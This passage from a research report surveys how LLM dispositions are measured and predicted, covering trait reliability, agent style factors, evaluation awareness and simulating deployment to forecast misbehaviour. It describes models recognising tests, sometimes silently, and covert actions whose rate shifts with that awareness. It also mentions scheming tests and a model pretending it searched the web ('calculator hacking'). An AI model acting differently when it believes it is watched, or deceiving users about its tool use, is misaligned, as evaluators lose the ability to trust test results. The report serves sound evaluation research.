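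However, a reliable average can still fail to predict behaviour in a new kind of situation. Suppose that, of the stable share of 0.3, only 0.1 is a tendency the model has everywhere and 0.2 is peculiar to the grain market. An average of ten sales has a reliability of 0.81, but its correlation with a ten-act average from another setting is only 0.1 / 0.37, or 0.27. Adding more sales cannot raise that correlation above 0.33.

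The observer would do better to collect one act from each of ten different settings. The average of those acts would correlate at 0.53 with an average from ten new settings, but at only 0.23 with a single act in a new setting. Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right, since averages may be predictable even when individual choices are not.

High reliability is easy to get from a language model by sending the same prompt many times, but it means very little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated samples from one model tend to converge on a single action. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave each model 90 trials, 30 in each condition, and most models chose consistently under identical conditions. This consistency is necessary for a disposition, but it does not show that the disposition extends to other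 conditions.

### Working styles in real agent records

Zhao and colleagues looked for traits in 345,667 published records of agents at work, covering 80 models, 50 scaffolds and 12 kinds of task. They calculated 318 features from a sample of 27,803 records. Of these features, 211 describe actions, such as how often an agent plans after making a decision, and 107 describe its choice of words. They then used a statistical model to subtract the average effects of the task and the scaffold.

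A feature had to pass three tests to count as a possible trait. It had to be reliable for the same model on the same kind of task, with a Spearman-Brown reliability of at least 0.7. It had to rank the models similarly across different tasks, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. Differences between models also had to account for at least a tenth of its remaining variation.

The first test left 179 features, the second 118 and the third 79. So about a third of the features that were reliable within a task did not carry over to other tasks, even by the lenient standard of a 0.3 correlation.

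Zhao and colleagues reduced the 79 features to six factors with factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements as a few underlying dimensions. Most of the factors describe a style of writing, although their names sound like character traits. A "responsible" model uses words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", and an "energetic" one cheerfully announces what it is about to check. Only two factors concern actions. A "planful" model states its next step almost every time, and a "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before acting.

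These styles shift from one generation of models to the next, so a profile of one model is a poor guide to its successor. Newer models tend to be more planful (release date correlates with this factor at 0.42), less responsible (−0.68) and less energetic (−0.53). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two most responsible models by far, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the least. Zhao and colleagues suspect the shift occurs because training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution, but they did not test this.

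The models' self-descriptions were no better a guide. When Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire, the average absolute correlation was 0.11. The correlation between extraversion and the energetic factor, which should match, was 0.07. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) suggests one possible reason. People sometimes favour one end of a questionnaire's scale whatever the question, and a model that does the same appears to have a consistent profile. A real trait should reappear when the researcher changes the questions or the task.

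None of the six factors measures whether an agent accepts a bad trade or breaks a rule. A planful agent could still plan a theft. Style is also much easier to measure than these choices, because it shows at every step. Even if single steps correlate with each other at only 0.01, an average over 1,000 steps has a reliability of 0.91. A consequential choice may occur only once in a run, and it can depend heavily on the situation, as it did in the AI Security Institute's office scenarios and in *HarvestBench*.

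### Agents without a task

An agent's choice of activity matters more than its choice of words. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could save notes and send messages to an operator, who replied briefly. Each of the six models had three runs of ten cycles.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, in which the model carried out projects, experimented on its own thinking, or philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 carried out projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each showed one pattern twice and another once, while Grok 4 showed each pattern once.

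Three runs per model are far too few to support Szeider's description of the most consistent models' behaviour as deterministic. A model that followed a pattern in only 37 per cent of its runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of following it three times in a row. The runs give better evidence that the models differ. If each run fell into one of the three patterns at random, at least three of the six models would each repeat one pattern in all three runs in only about 2 per cent of experiments. This figure overstates the evidence, because Szeider drew up the patterns after seeing the runs.

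Szeider suggests the patterns could help predict what agents do when a task is ambiguous or something goes wrong, but the experiment did not include such situations. A researcher could give the same models vague instructions and check whether those that invented projects when left alone also take on more work than the user asked for.

### Predictions for new tasks

Two studies tested predictions on new tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities on a scale from −3 to 3: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They also wrote seven system prompts that pushed a model to different points on each scale. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured value followed the prompt with a correlation of at least 0.9. This is a good sign that the scale responds to what it is meant to measure,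 but it means that a value measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

To test prediction, they trained a program to guess whether a particular model would answer a question correctly. The first version received ratings of the 18 abilities the question required. The second also received ratings of the propensities that suited the question. They scored the guesses with the AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

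On six existing benchmarks, the propensity ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen. It improved for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.007). When the program had seen questions from the same benchmark, the gain was only 0.0015 and could be due to chance.

The gain on new benchmarks is small, and it is only indirect evidence that dispositions transfer. The program received ratings of the questions, not the values that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured for each model. It also predicted correct answers rather than choices such as accepting an offer.

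In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared 100 open-weight models more directly. They took 500 recorded attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, with 10,388 actions in all. They calculated the probability each model gave to each recorded action in its situation, then subtracted that model's average. The resulting 10,388 numbers are the model's position on a map. Two models are close together if they give high probability to the same actions in the same situations.

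They then tested the models on new tasks in ALFWorld and three other settings, and predicted each model's success rate from the results of its nearest neighbours on the map. The table shows how well these predictions correlated with the actual rates, compared with predictions from the model's size. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how much more alike the neighbours' action sequences were than those of other models.

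| Setting | Prediction from size | Prediction from neighbours | Similarity of neighbours' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| MiniWoB++ (using web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The map worked best in the game that supplied its data and next best in another text game. On web pages, a model's size predicted its success better than its neighbours on the map did. Neighbours might also act alike because they are equally capable, since strong models often find the same short route. After Fujikawa and colleagues controlled for success and size, neighbours in ALFWorld still acted alike, but in the other settings the similarity was weak and disappeared on some measures.

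Each model attempted each task only once, so chance may have blurred some of the similarities. The method also needs the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Many commercial interfaces do not return it, so an outside observer cannot place those models on the map.

### When a model recognises a test

A prediction can also fail because the model treats tests and real use differently. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested evaluation awareness. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test may be less careful with customers than it was in the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may instead behave badly in a test because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

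An outside observer can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported the same year that the rate of such statements rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models in the AI Security Institute's propensity experiment also wrote that they suspected a test.

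The observer can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and found AUROC values of up to 0.83. AUROC here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best of these models did worse than a simple human baseline. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found values from 0.76 to 0.89, with the highest for Claude Opus 4.6. They used different transcripts and questions from Needham's, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of progress. But within each developer's range, the newest model that Li and colleagues tested did best.

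Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. The results also depended on which model had written the replies in a transcript. Every model that judged the transcripts found real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than conversations with other models. A study that took its real conversations mainly from Claude could therefore make all the judges look better at spotting tests.

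A high score shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. While working, it may never consider whether it is being tested. A model that does recognise a test may also not mention it. Models that answer without a reasoning stage mentioned evaluations in under 1 per cent of cases, but this may only be because their output had no place for such reasoning.

Model activations also give some reason to think that a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the activations of six models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore encode some difference between the two, though perhaps only a difference in format that does not affect behaviour.

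*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more revealing method. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its programs during tests but not in real use. If the hints appear but the model's reasoning does not mention a test, the model has probably recognised the test silently. The method works only because the researchers gave the model this habit, and most models have no such visible sign.

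### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether evaluation awareness affects a model's choices, a researcher has to change that awareness and see whether the choices change. The same paper reports that Schoen and colleagues did this in 2025 by inserting statements about being tested into a model's reasoning or removing them, and that the rate of covert actions changed. This is stronger evidence than the finding, also from 2026, that models which mention a test often behave more safely. That finding has another possible explanation, since a careful model might be more likely both to notice a test and to behave well.

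Other results point to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, likewise concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

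These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on what it is deciding. A model might recognise the grain market as an experiment and still have no reason to change its price, but behave differently when the test offers a forbidden tool. The observer should therefore measure the effect on the choice she is studying. She could make the same offer in an obviously artificial prompt and in one that closely copies a real customer's message. A difference in the model's choices would show that the presentation matters, provided the two prompts differ in nothing else that affects the choice.

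*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Comparing predictions with real use

The most direct check is to predict what a model will do with real users and then compare the prediction with what it did. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations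 with the new model.

This procedure largely avoids the signs that reveal a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from each group of conventional tests as tests. It did the same for only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any prediction that gets those differences roughly right will have a high correlation. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. The rate changed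 by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of these, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

The simulation did better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a conventional test made up of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92 per cent of cases. The challenging prompts did so in 54 per cent of the same cases, which is close to chance. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but these results suggest that they are a poor guide to whether users will see those weaknesses more or less often.

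The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, and changes in what users wrote mattered much less. Without the technical differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

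Outsiders without OpenAI's records can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, the predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The predictions were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons. An observer could use the same conversations to compare models from several developers, but Williams and colleagues checked the predictions only for OpenAI's models.

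Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in records of programming work by OpenAI's staff. When this model could consult the original record, the code and other aids, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 49.5 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge did so in 11.6 per cent.

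Even good simulations of this kind will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million. Records of real use help only if somebody checks them for the right behaviour. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that companies already track clicks and how many users return, but that these figures measure whether a product serves the company's goals, not the user's.

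Replaying old conversations works less well for groups of agents. Suppose the observer wants to know how E would behave in A's place in the trading version of the grain market. She can show E the offers that A received and record E's answers. But B, C and D made those offers after seeing what A had accepted, and they might have offered E different prices. The replay can predict E's reply to each old offer, but she has to run the market with E in it to learn which offers E would receive.
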